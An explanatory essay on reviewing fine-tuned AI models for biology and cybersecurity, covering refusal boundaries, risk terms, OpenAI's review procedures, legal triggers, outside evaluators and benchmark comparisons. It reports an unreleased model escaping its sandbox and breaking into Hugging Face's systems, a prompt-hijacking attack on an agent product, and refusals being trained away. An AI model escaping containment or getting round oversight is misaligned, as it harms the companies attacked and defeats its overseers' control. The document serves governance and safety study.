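# Risk-benefit review of fine-tuning AI models for specialised domains with hazardous capabilities

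## Fine-tuning, hazardous fields and the terms of a review

A general-purpose AI model can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Developers often train such a model further for one field, and in a few fields, most clearly biology and cybersecurity, the skill that helps a researcher would also help an attacker. A model that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine may help someone else prepare a pathogen, and a model that finds weaknesses in software can help people repair or exploit them. Before releasing a model like this, a developer carries out a risk-benefit review. The developer estimates what the model would do for legitimate users and what it could do for someone who means harm, then decides whether to release it, to whom and on what conditions.

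The best documented reviews come from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In 2026 it released a series of biology models called GPT-Rosalind and a series of cybersecurity models with names such as GPT-5.4-Cyber. Most of these models were made by fine-tuning.

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer sets them by training the model on a very large amount of text and then on tasks with graded answers. Fine-tuning continues this training on a narrower set of data or tasks, such as laboratory protocols or exercises in reading faulty code. The weights change slightly, and the model usually keeps most of its earlier abilities. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model, and the model after it is called a domain-tuned model.

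### Added skill and a moved refusal boundary

In a hazardous field, fine-tuning can add skill and can also change which requests a model will answer. It adds skill by training the model on material or tasks that the base model handled badly. Developers train general models to decline certain requests, and the line between what a model answers and what it declines is its refusal boundary. A cautious boundary also stops a good deal of honest work, because a hospital's security team and a criminal may word the same question identically. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Fine-tuning on examples in which the model answers such questions moves the boundary outwards, so the model declines fewer of them.

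OpenAI's cybersecurity models combine the two effects in different proportions. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, describes both a lower refusal boundary for legitimate security work and new capabilities such as reverse engineering compiled programs, which means working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a month later, changed almost only the refusal boundary. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that OpenAI trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cybersecurity test. By June, Axios quoted OpenAI describing an update as "more permissive and more capable" in *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

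A model's refusals can come from its weights or from classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests or replies and block suspicious ones. Fine-tuning changes only the refusals in the weights. A developer can switch off a classifier for an approved customer without changing the model, but a refusal in the weights normally stays until someone trains it away. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* gives figures that show how much refusals in the weights can matter. OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue, gives them the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with the system-level cyber guardrails removed, but that model still completed only 2% of a set of higher-risk security requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had specifically trained to refuse less, completed 95%.

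That gap does not show a difference in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than plain Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them, according to The Next Web. OpenAI attributed this to shorter and less detailed write-ups.

The share of requests that end in a useful answer is roughly the share the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are right. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a base model answers 20 of every 100 questions from a security professional and gets 70% of those 20 right, which makes 14 useful answers. Extra training that raises accuracy to 80% brings the total to 16. Moving the refusal boundary so that the model answers 90 questions, with accuracy unchanged, brings it to 63. When the base model is already skilled and refuses often, moving the boundary adds far more useful answers than improving accuracy does, for honest and dishonest users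 alike.

Training can also make a model more restrictive. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its general model of autumn 2026, to decline a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A specialised release need not involve any fine-tuning. GPT-Rosalind-6, the biology model of October 2026, has the same weights as Astra, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). It differs only in the limit on what it answers and in who may use it.

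### A failed protocol and a software flaw

A student follows the published recipe for copying a stretch of DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, a routine laboratory method, but gets no usable product. An experienced colleague would ask about the temperature at which the short starter strands attach, see that it was a few degrees too high, and save her a week. A model with good laboratory skill can do the same. Her question is harmless, but the ability to reason back from a failed result to the step that caused it is general, and it would equally help someone stuck halfway through growing something lethal. Much of this know-how is tacit, learned at the bench and seldom written down, so lacking it has been a real obstacle for amateurs.

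OpenAI's own testing reflects this overlap. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the tests and safeguards for that release, lists one test of reasoning about real laboratory protocols as a measure of benefit and two other tests of protocol troubleshooting as measures of biological risk. For one of the risk tests, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used, introduced realistic mistakes such as a poor homogenisation technique, described the failed outcome and asked for the fix. A better score on that test means the model is more useful to a vaccine laboratory but also a greater biosecurity risk, and no refinement of the test would separate the two.

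If a model declines every question about growing viruses, it gives a vaccine laboratory no help with them, but if it answers them, it also answers them for anyone else with an account.

In cybersecurity, a typical flaw is in a program that reads the length of the next piece of data from a file and uses that number without checking it. If someone supplies a false length, the program reads past the end of its memory and private data leaks out. Finding the error is harder than fixing it, which may take one line of code to check the length first. Until users install the fix, though, an intruder could also use the finding to break in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI's researchers found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser with GPT-6 Cyber, a further-trained version of Astra. Mozilla, which makes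 the browser, has released fixes for many of them. An attacker who had the same list a few weeks earlier could have tried to break in through any of the 81 flaws.

The fields differ in how long hazardous information stays useful, which matters for a review. A software flaw is useless to an attacker once everybody has installed the patch, so defenders can lower the hazard by acting quickly. Advice on a laboratory procedure does not become obsolete in this way.

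### The terms of risk

Risk, in its simplest form, is probability times severity:

risk = p × S

Here p is the chance that a harm happens over some period and S is how bad it would be. Inherent risk is the value without any safeguards, and residual risk is the value with them. Marginal risk is the part the model adds beyond what existing models, tools and publications already make possible.

In another invented example, an attack would kill 5,000 people, and the yearly chance that somebody manages it with existing tools is 1 in 10,000, which gives 0.5 expected deaths a year. If releasing a new model without safeguards would raise the chance to 1 in 1,000, the inherent risk is 5 expected deaths a year. If user checks and monitoring cut the chance to 1 in 5,000, the residual risk is 1 expected death a year. The marginal risk of releasing the model with those safeguards is then 1 minus 0.5,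 or 0.5 expected deaths a year.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task. If one novice in ten can finish a procedure with a search engine and a textbook, and one in four can when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift depends on the user, since an expert who would have succeeded anyway gains little. Uplift and the number of people who try both affect p.

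Uplift and marginal risk are both measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change a review's conclusion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, measures biological and chemical uplift against the tools available in 2021. As other companies publish stronger models, a new model's uplift over that fixed baseline remains large while its marginal risk over what people can already get may shrink, so a developer could honestly report both findings about the same model.

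A review also needs a cut-off for severity, and OpenAI has two. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. A cyberattack that caused five billion dollars in damage would fall under the second document but well below the threshold in the first.

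Nobody has a trustworthy figure for p. Attacks of this size are too rare to estimate it from past cases, and a developer learns little about the people who might attempt one. Developers therefore rely on something they can test, a capability threshold, which is a defined level of hazardous capability at which their policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, High and, above it, Critical. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help, relative to that 2021 baseline, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained in September 2026, a model reaches Critical when, given suitable tools and access, it can discover unknown weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human direction. Astra was the first model the company placed at Critical. High requires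 safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. These definitions come from the second version of OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A threshold serves as a proxy for inherent risk. To estimate the most an attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI runs its hazard tests on a version that almost never refuses. It treats even that result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

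If the developer measures hazard with refusals removed, then refusal counts as a safeguard. Fine-tuning that adds skill raises the inherent risk, while fine-tuning that moves the boundary so the model refuses less leaves the inherent risk unchanged but weakens that safeguard, so the residual risk rises unless another safeguard compensates. In OpenAI's specialised releases, the substitute is trusted access, meaning release only to people or organisations the company has checked and approved. A reviewer who looks only at capability scores will miss the added risk from a moved boundary, because the scores barely change.

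### What a review must answer

Four questions follow from these terms.

1. What do legitimate users gain, compared with the base model they already have? For GPT-Rosalind the hoped-for gain lies in the early stages of drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the usual path from a drug target to American approval at 10 to 15 years, and the company expects improvements at the start to compound later.
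2. What hazard does the fine-tuning add, through skill and through the boundary?
3. What reduces that hazard, and how well does it work?
4. Who accepts the risk that remains? Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person or body to go ahead anyway. Under its governance framework OpenAI documents why it finds the remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would stop holding.

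The answers depend on one another. Vetting customers lowers the hazard but also shuts out small laboratories that cannot pass, so the answer to the third question may require revising the answer to the first.

OpenAI's procedure deals with the last three more fully than with the first. Under the Preparedness Framework, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considers the level of capability, the associated risks, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. Benefit is not one of these four grounds, so a large benefit does not formally justify a larger risk. This protects against a developer talking itself into a dangerous release because the product is exciting, but it also means the review can approve a model that hardly improves on its base, as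 long as the safeguards pass.

### Who does the tuning

A developer that tunes its own model has the most control. It chooses the training data, so it can leave out virology while adding medicinal chemistry. It decides how far to move the boundary, tests the result before anyone outside uses it, picks the customers, monitors their use and can withdraw access later. A reviewer can set terms at each of these points or refuse the release outright. The developer's main weakness is that it may not see how the model is used after release. OpenAI warned that it may limit access to its permissive models where it keeps no record of requests, or where customers reach the model through another company's platform and OpenAI can see less about the user and the purpose.

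When a customer tunes a model through a developer's service, the customer supplies the data and the developer's computers do the training. The developer keeps the weights, so it can still log requests, test the tuned version and shut it down. But it may not know what the customer intends. A file of laboratory records may come from a drug company or from someone who intends harm, and even harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. The reviewer makes the main decisions before tuning starts: whether to offer it on this model, to which customers, and with what screening of uploaded files. OpenAI counts enabling fine-tuning as a change in deployment conditions that can bring a model, even an old one, back under its framework. Once a model has been tuned, it is useful to test that version for hazardous capabilities and weakened refusals, since the original model's results no longer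 apply.

With open weights, anyone can download the parameters and train them further on their own machines. The developer cannot see what they do or take the model back. A refusal boundary offers little protection because a downloader can train it away. Some security researchers complain that attackers already use open-weight models with the guardrails removed while defenders work under restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Residual risk is therefore close to inherent risk. Almost everything a reviewer controls comes before publication: what goes into the training data, how hard testers try to bring out hazardous skill, and whether to publish the weights. OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if the weights will be released, since attackers will be able to do it too.

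## Who reviews a fine-tuned model, and what sets off a review

When a developer tunes its own model, its own employees do most of the review and one of its executives makes the decision. Outsiders may test the model too. European and Californian law require large developers to report on their models, but not to wait for a regulator's approval before release.

### From proposal to decision at OpenAI

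Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a new or updated release needs review if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold and no earlier safeguards report covers the resulting risk. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the June 2026 biology model, clearly needed review because its base model, GPT-5.5, already counted as High in biology, and the new version would answer questions that GPT-5.5 declined.

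The next step is the threat model, which describes who might cause severe harm with the AI model and how. OpenAI keeps one for each field it tracks, and the Safety Advisory Group approves it. In biology, the threat model for the High level centres on the novice named in that threshold, which largely decides which tests are worth running. Novices tend to get stuck when a procedure fails, so the tests include a lot of troubleshooting.

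Staff then run automated tests and compare the results with levels of concern they set beforehand. In one test, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had to pick the one working protein out of five similar candidates. OpenAI proposed a 50% success rate as the level of concern, compared with 20% for guessing. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group may decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or order a deeper study such as a laboratory trial. It considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores.

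If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a safeguards plan. They list the plausible routes to harm, match each route with safeguards, and choose how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards with little new stress-testing, which works for routine updates. But GPT-Rosalind-5.5 needed its own plan because it lacks two protections that OpenAI applies to its flagship models: refusing sophisticated biology questions and automatically blocking suspicious answers in real time. The Safety Advisory Group approved a plan that relies mainly on checking customers.

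The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose different conditions. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision and accepts the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and reverse a decision.

The advisory group has no veto. Leadership appoints its members and chair, usually for a year at a time, and can decide without the group, which the framework denies any power to "filibuster". This arrangement makes one identifiable person answerable for the outcome and prevents a committee from stalling an urgent fix. But it also gives members some reason to be agreeable, because their reappointment depends on the people who want to ship the product. The board committee is the only body in the chain that can overrule the chief executive, but the framework does not require its consent to each release,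 so it reviews a release only if it chooses to.

The group also depends on the staff who run the tests and write the reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the Financial Times is right, the committee still formally exists but may have weaker evidence to review.

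### Review before release

The Preparedness Framework focuses mostly on the point just before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes research, internal deployment and external deployment as three stages, and a model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Once employees start using a model, the company focuses on testing its behaviour and monitoring it closely. At external release, misuse by customers becomes a main concern.

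Much of the interest in the early stages comes from an incident in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes.

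Astra went through a version of this early review in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that the unfinished model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The following month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

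Early review is important for domain-tuned cybersecurity models because the tuned version, which refuses less and may be more skilled, exists inside the company before any customer can use it. Customer checks don't reduce the risk during that period, so the company has to rely on sandboxes, monitoring and limits on which employees can use the model.

### New assessment or inherited assessment

A developer may produce dozens of variants of one model, and fully testing each would mostly waste time, so developers rely on the base model's assessment for some variants. At OpenAI, a fine-tuned version of a model rated below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly.

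The inheritance rule is reasonable for models below OpenAI's High threshold. OpenAI tests for hazardous capability with refusals removed, so fine-tuning that only weakens refusals cannot push a model over the threshold, though added skill can. This reasoning fails once a model is rated High, because refusals then count as a safeguard, and a tuned version with the same skill as its base may still need a new safeguards plan. OpenAI's recent flagship models are High in biology, so simple inheritance is of little use for the releases that matter most here.

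OpenAI retested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in biology, where it was rated High, below Critical, and found that its cybersecurity skill was no greater than GPT-5.5's. For AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, OpenAI relied on GPT-5.5's rating because the extra training data was biological. This seems reasonable because more data about proteins is unlikely to make a model better at AI engineering.

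It is less certain that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 kept GPT-5.5's refusal of harmful cybersecurity requests. It is meant to, but the system card gives no figures showing that it did. OpenAI had just trained the model to stop declining a large class of biology questions, and that kind of training can weaken refusals in other areas. Rerunning the base model's cybersecurity refusal tests on the tuned version would be an easy way to find out.

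Inheritance can also hide an increase in capability. Fine-tuning can draw out abilities that earlier tests missed, so a biology fine-tune may reveal that the base model's score was too low. The exception for a significant increase in capability only helps if somebody measures the increase, and a developer that skips the tests may never have reason to believe there was one.

Small updates can also add up. In an invented example, a base model scores 45 on a hazard test where the level of concern is 60, and five successive updates each add 4 points. No update looks significant compared with the version before it, but the fifth brings the score to 65. The developer would catch this only by comparing each version with the last one it fully assessed.

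Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a rule of this kind in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It required a new comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the effective compute (computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) of the last model assessed this way, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to emphasise periodic risk reports, so those numbers are now an example of how such a rule can work.

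The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has no such numbers. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. When a model nears a threshold, internal councils review the response, whereas Anthropic has a named officer for this.

These triggers all depend on a rise in capability, so none would reliably set off a review of a version that is no more skilled but refuses far less. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by also reopening a review when a significant change in deployment conditions makes the old reports inapplicable. The Safety Advisory Group must judge whether a change in what the model refuses counts as such a change.

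Thresholds also don't help once the base model has reached the highest one. Astra was already Critical in cybersecurity when OpenAI tuned it to make GPT-6 Cyber, so the new model had no higher level to reach. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Cyber still outperformed Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including ones Astra didn't refuse. A reviewer has to compare the two models directly to notice a change like this.

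### The European and Californian triggers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, and heavier duties where the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect society widely. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute (total arithmetic operations) used to train the original. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the Act's threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations, so the modifier becomes a provider above about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

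The one-third test does not apply to a developer tuning its own model. The guidelines treat that work as further development of the same model, which the developer must already keep under review. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to updating its European report on a model when something materially undermines the grounds for accepting the risk, such as further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. It also reconsiders the reports on its most capable models every six months. It may skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for all this in Europe, and its board oversees this work.

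California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including operations used in later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

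The law has no numerical definition of "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their own frameworks how they apply the term, so a company that wants to release a domain-tuned model largely writes the test for whether it must publish a new report. OpenAI's framework provides for lighter-touch tests when the company releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risk has materially changed. Both triggers depend on the company's judgement.

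### What a compute test misses

A common approximation for the compute used in training a language model is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word-pieces the model reads during training. Suppose a small company tunes a model with 200 billion parameters, and the original developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train it. The company has 10,000 worked laboratory problems of 5,000 tokens each and runs through them three times, which makes 150 million tokens. The compute is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10⁸), or 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. The European line is a third of 3 × 10²⁶, which is 10²⁶. The company's run is more than 500,000 times too small to reach it.

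Reinforcement learning uses far more compute, because the model attempts each task many times. If the company used 10,000 times as much compute, it would reach 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one fifty-fifth of the line. Even if it did not know the original model's compute and used the substitute figure, it would be only a little over halfway to the line. In California the company would not count as a frontier developer, because it has not itself used 10²⁶ operations.

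A fine-tune this small can still change the hazard a great deal, because the base model learned its biology or programming during the original training and the fine-tune may only need to teach it to answer. That is largely how GPT-5.6-Cyber came to complete so many security requests that GPT-5.6 Sol would not. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a more extreme case. It shares Astra's weights, so it took no extra training compute, yet approved users get answers that Astra would refuse to give.

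The test is also too broad in some cases, because a huge training run on film or music could make a company a provider without adding any biological hazard.

A company can work out before it starts fine-tuning whether the one-third rule applies, a regulator can check the calculation, and thousands of firms that tune models for accounting or customer service never have to think about it. But a trigger based on content would cover the gap better. Developers would have to review any fine-tune that uses data from a hazardous field or makes the model refuse fewer requests in that field, however little compute it takes. This would be harder to enforce, because regulators would need to know what is in the training data.

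### Reviewers from outside

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test OpenAI's models and products under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's experts at first thought attackers could not use the flaws. They then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the whole attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI's own testing had not caught this.

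Outside testing of general models does not automatically extend to their tuned versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no comparable section on outside hazard testing. Two biosecurity organisations, SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific, supplied or helped write test questions, but OpenAI does not name any outside body that independently tested the finished model's hazards. Help Net Security reported that Dragos, an industrial security firm, worked with OpenAI to test the protections on OpenAI's permissive cybersecurity models in a controlled laboratory. Under the Preparedness Framework, outside testing happens when OpenAI considers it warranted and can find a suitable tester.

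In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had access close to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same level of access in September, but the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire had narrower terms. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally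 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Critics thought this fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. These restrictions are serious because employees' messages and unplanned conversations would show an outsider what the official reports leave out.

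What the assessors will study is a larger limitation for domain-tuned models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will ask whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. These questions also matter for specialised models, but none of the four is assigned to judge whether a biology model answers too much or whether OpenAI checks its biology customers well enough.

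The US government reportedly helped approve the early users of GPT-5.6. If so, officials were reviewing customers, which is arguably more useful than reviewing the model when its main safeguard is restricted access. Reviewing customers also gives a government influence over which companies and laboratories get the best tools first. Governments can also act after incidents occur. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

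### Universities, small companies and open weights

A university group or small company that tunes a model will almost never reach the European threshold or count as a frontier developer in California. The review it gets depends mainly on where it does the tuning.

When a laboratory uses a developer's fine-tuning service, the developer has reviewed the service. Under OpenAI's framework, one review covers the whole service, with no separate review of each customer's version. A laboratory that uploads its own records relies on whatever screening the service applies to files and on monitoring afterwards. Its tuned model does not get a Capabilities Report or go before an advisory group.

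If the group downloads open weights, the last review took place before the weights were released, when reviewers could not know what data the group would use. A graduate student could tune an open-weight model on virology papers and post the result online, and neither the EU's one-third rule nor SB 53 would require anyone to review it first. The licence may prohibit harmful use, but it can be enforced only if somebody notices a breach. A university committee on dual-use research may examine the project if its remit covers software, and a funder may attach conditions. A small company with no such committee or funder would have to set up its own review.

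## Measuring what fine-tuning adds to usefulness and to hazard

Reviewers of a fine-tuned model need to know what the tuning changed. The tuned model's high score on a biology test doesn't show this, because the base model may have scored almost as high. Testers therefore give both models the same questions, tools and number of attempts, and compare their scores. Some tests resemble the work customers would do with the model, and others resemble the steps at which an attacker would need help.

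### The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 results

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a detailed public example of such measurement. It compares the model with its base, GPT-5.5, on four tests of usefulness and six of hazard.

| Test | Purpose | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | Usefulness | 27.5% | 25.1% | +2.4 |
| Genomics | Usefulness | 21.6% | 20.4% | +1.2 |
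| Applied research | Usefulness | 63.4% | 58.8% | +4.6 |
| Laboratory work | Usefulness | 63.2% | 55.8% | +7.4 |
| Troubleshooting, unpublished protocols | Hazard | 53.3% | 44.1% | +9.2 |
| Troubleshooting, published protocols | Hazard | 36.4% | 37.3% | −0.9 |
| Biorisk knowledge | Hazard | 81.1% | 78.3% | +2.8 |
| Virology troubleshooting | Hazard | 51.2% | 53.7% | −2.5 |
| Protein binding | Hazard | 3.1% | 0.4% | +2.7 |
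| DNA design | Hazard | 13.6% | 13.8% | −0.2 |

The usefulness tests follow the work of a drug researcher. In medicinal chemistry, the model interprets chemical structures, predicts how potent or toxic a molecule would be, chooses which variant to develop and works out how to make it. In genomics, it receives realistic data and has to plan the analysis, check the data's quality and reach a conclusion that someone could act on. The applied research test uses tasks from practising scientists, and outside experts judge the model's work. In the laboratory test, the model has to connect a change in a real protocol with a change in the result.

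All four scores rose, but the gains in chemistry and genomics were small. The model also used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 in genomics.

On the hazard side, the two troubleshooting tests differ mainly in their sources. One has 108 questions based on published protocols to which glaring errors were added. The other is the test built from 52 of scientists' own procedures, so the model can't have seen the answers online. The biorisk knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about all five stages of creating a biological threat, especially where tacit knowledge is the obstacle. The virology test uses SecureBio's questions about experiments that went wrong, and a question may have several right answers.

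The last two tests concern design. On the five-protein test, both models scored below chance, probably because nobody told them that exactly one candidate worked, so they could name several or none. In the DNA test, the model designs sequences that certain gene-controlling proteins should bind tightly. OpenAI would consider the capability significant if the model beat a free design program 80% of the time, and neither model came close.

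The largest gain in the comparison, 9.2 points, was on a hazard test, and the next largest, 7.4 points, was on the laboratory test, which OpenAI counts as a benefit. In both tests the model reasons about why a real laboratory procedure gave a particular result, so it would be odd if only one score had risen. A reviewer who counted the 7.4 points as a benefit and the 9.2 points as a separate hazard would largely be counting the same improvement twice.

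OpenAI also ran the hazard tests on GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing per answer as GPT-5.5. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat Pro on the unpublished protocols, 53.3% to 49.6%, so fine-tuning improved this skill more than the extra computing did. Pro scored higher on virology and, by half a point, on biorisk knowledge. OpenAI says it did not train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology or on creating biological threats, and the virology score is consistent with that.

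OpenAI wrote that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 met or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every hazard test except virology troubleshooting, but the tables show lower scores on three of the six tests. Two of the drops are tiny, 0.9 points on published protocols (about one question in 108) and one prompt in 550 on DNA design. OpenAI may have treated these as ties, which would be reasonable, but the card contains no margins of error and no rule for what counts as a tie. The discrepancy does not affect the model's rating, since OpenAI was already treating it as High in biology.

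### How large a difference has to be

The test on unpublished protocols has three questions for each of the 52 procedures, or 156 in all. A gain of 9.2 points means that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 got about 14 more of them right. Whether chance could explain 14 depends on how often the two models disagreed. Let b be the number of questions that only the tuned model got right, c the number that only the base model got right, and n the total. Then

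gain = (b − c) / n

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose (the splits are invented) that the tuned model fixed 22 of the base model's mistakes and made 8 new ones. The gain is 9.0 points with a margin of error of 6.7, so the improvement is very probably real. If the tuned model instead fixed 45 mistakes and made 31 new ones, the gain would be the same, but the margin would be 10.9 and the true change could be zero.

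OpenAI could settle this by publishing b and c. Its scores don't correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 156, which suggests that it averaged several attempts at each question. That would reduce the margin somewhat, but the smaller changes in the table, such as 1.2 points in genomics, may well be noise.

### What to do with refusals

A refusal on a test shows what the model will do, but it gives no information about what the model could do, and testers have three ways to score it. If a model refuses R of N questions and gets C right, then:

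- counting refusals as wrong gives C / N
- leaving them out gives C / (N − R)
- counting them as right gives (C + R) / N

How refusals are scored hardly matters when they are rare. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a test of specialised biology on which Beam, the company's open-weight model, refused 4.9% of the time. Beam scored 37.9% with refusals counted as wrong and 39.8% with them left out. Counting them as right would give 42.8%.

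When refusals are common, how evaluators treat them can decide the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than the human experts on the same test.

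Counting refusals as right never understates a model's skill, so it is sensible when a developer is deciding whether a model might have crossed a capability threshold. In a paired comparison, though, it can badly mislead. Suppose that on an invented test of 100 hazardous questions, the base model gets 36 right, gets 24 wrong and refuses 40, while the tuned model answers all 100 and gets 62 right. Counting refusals as right gives the base model 76 and the tuned model 62, so tuning appears to have reduced hazardous skill even though the tuned model gave more correct answers.

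| How refusals count | Base model | Tuned model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 36% | 62% | +26 |
| Left out | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| As right | 76% | 62% | −14 |

If refusals count as correct answers, tuning seems to have made the model less hazardous. A user of the two models would notice the 26-point gain. The 2-point gain is closer to the change in skill, but the 40 questions the base model refused may have been harder or easier than the rest. Reflection AI gives a similar warning about scores that exclude refusals, since different models may refuse different questions.

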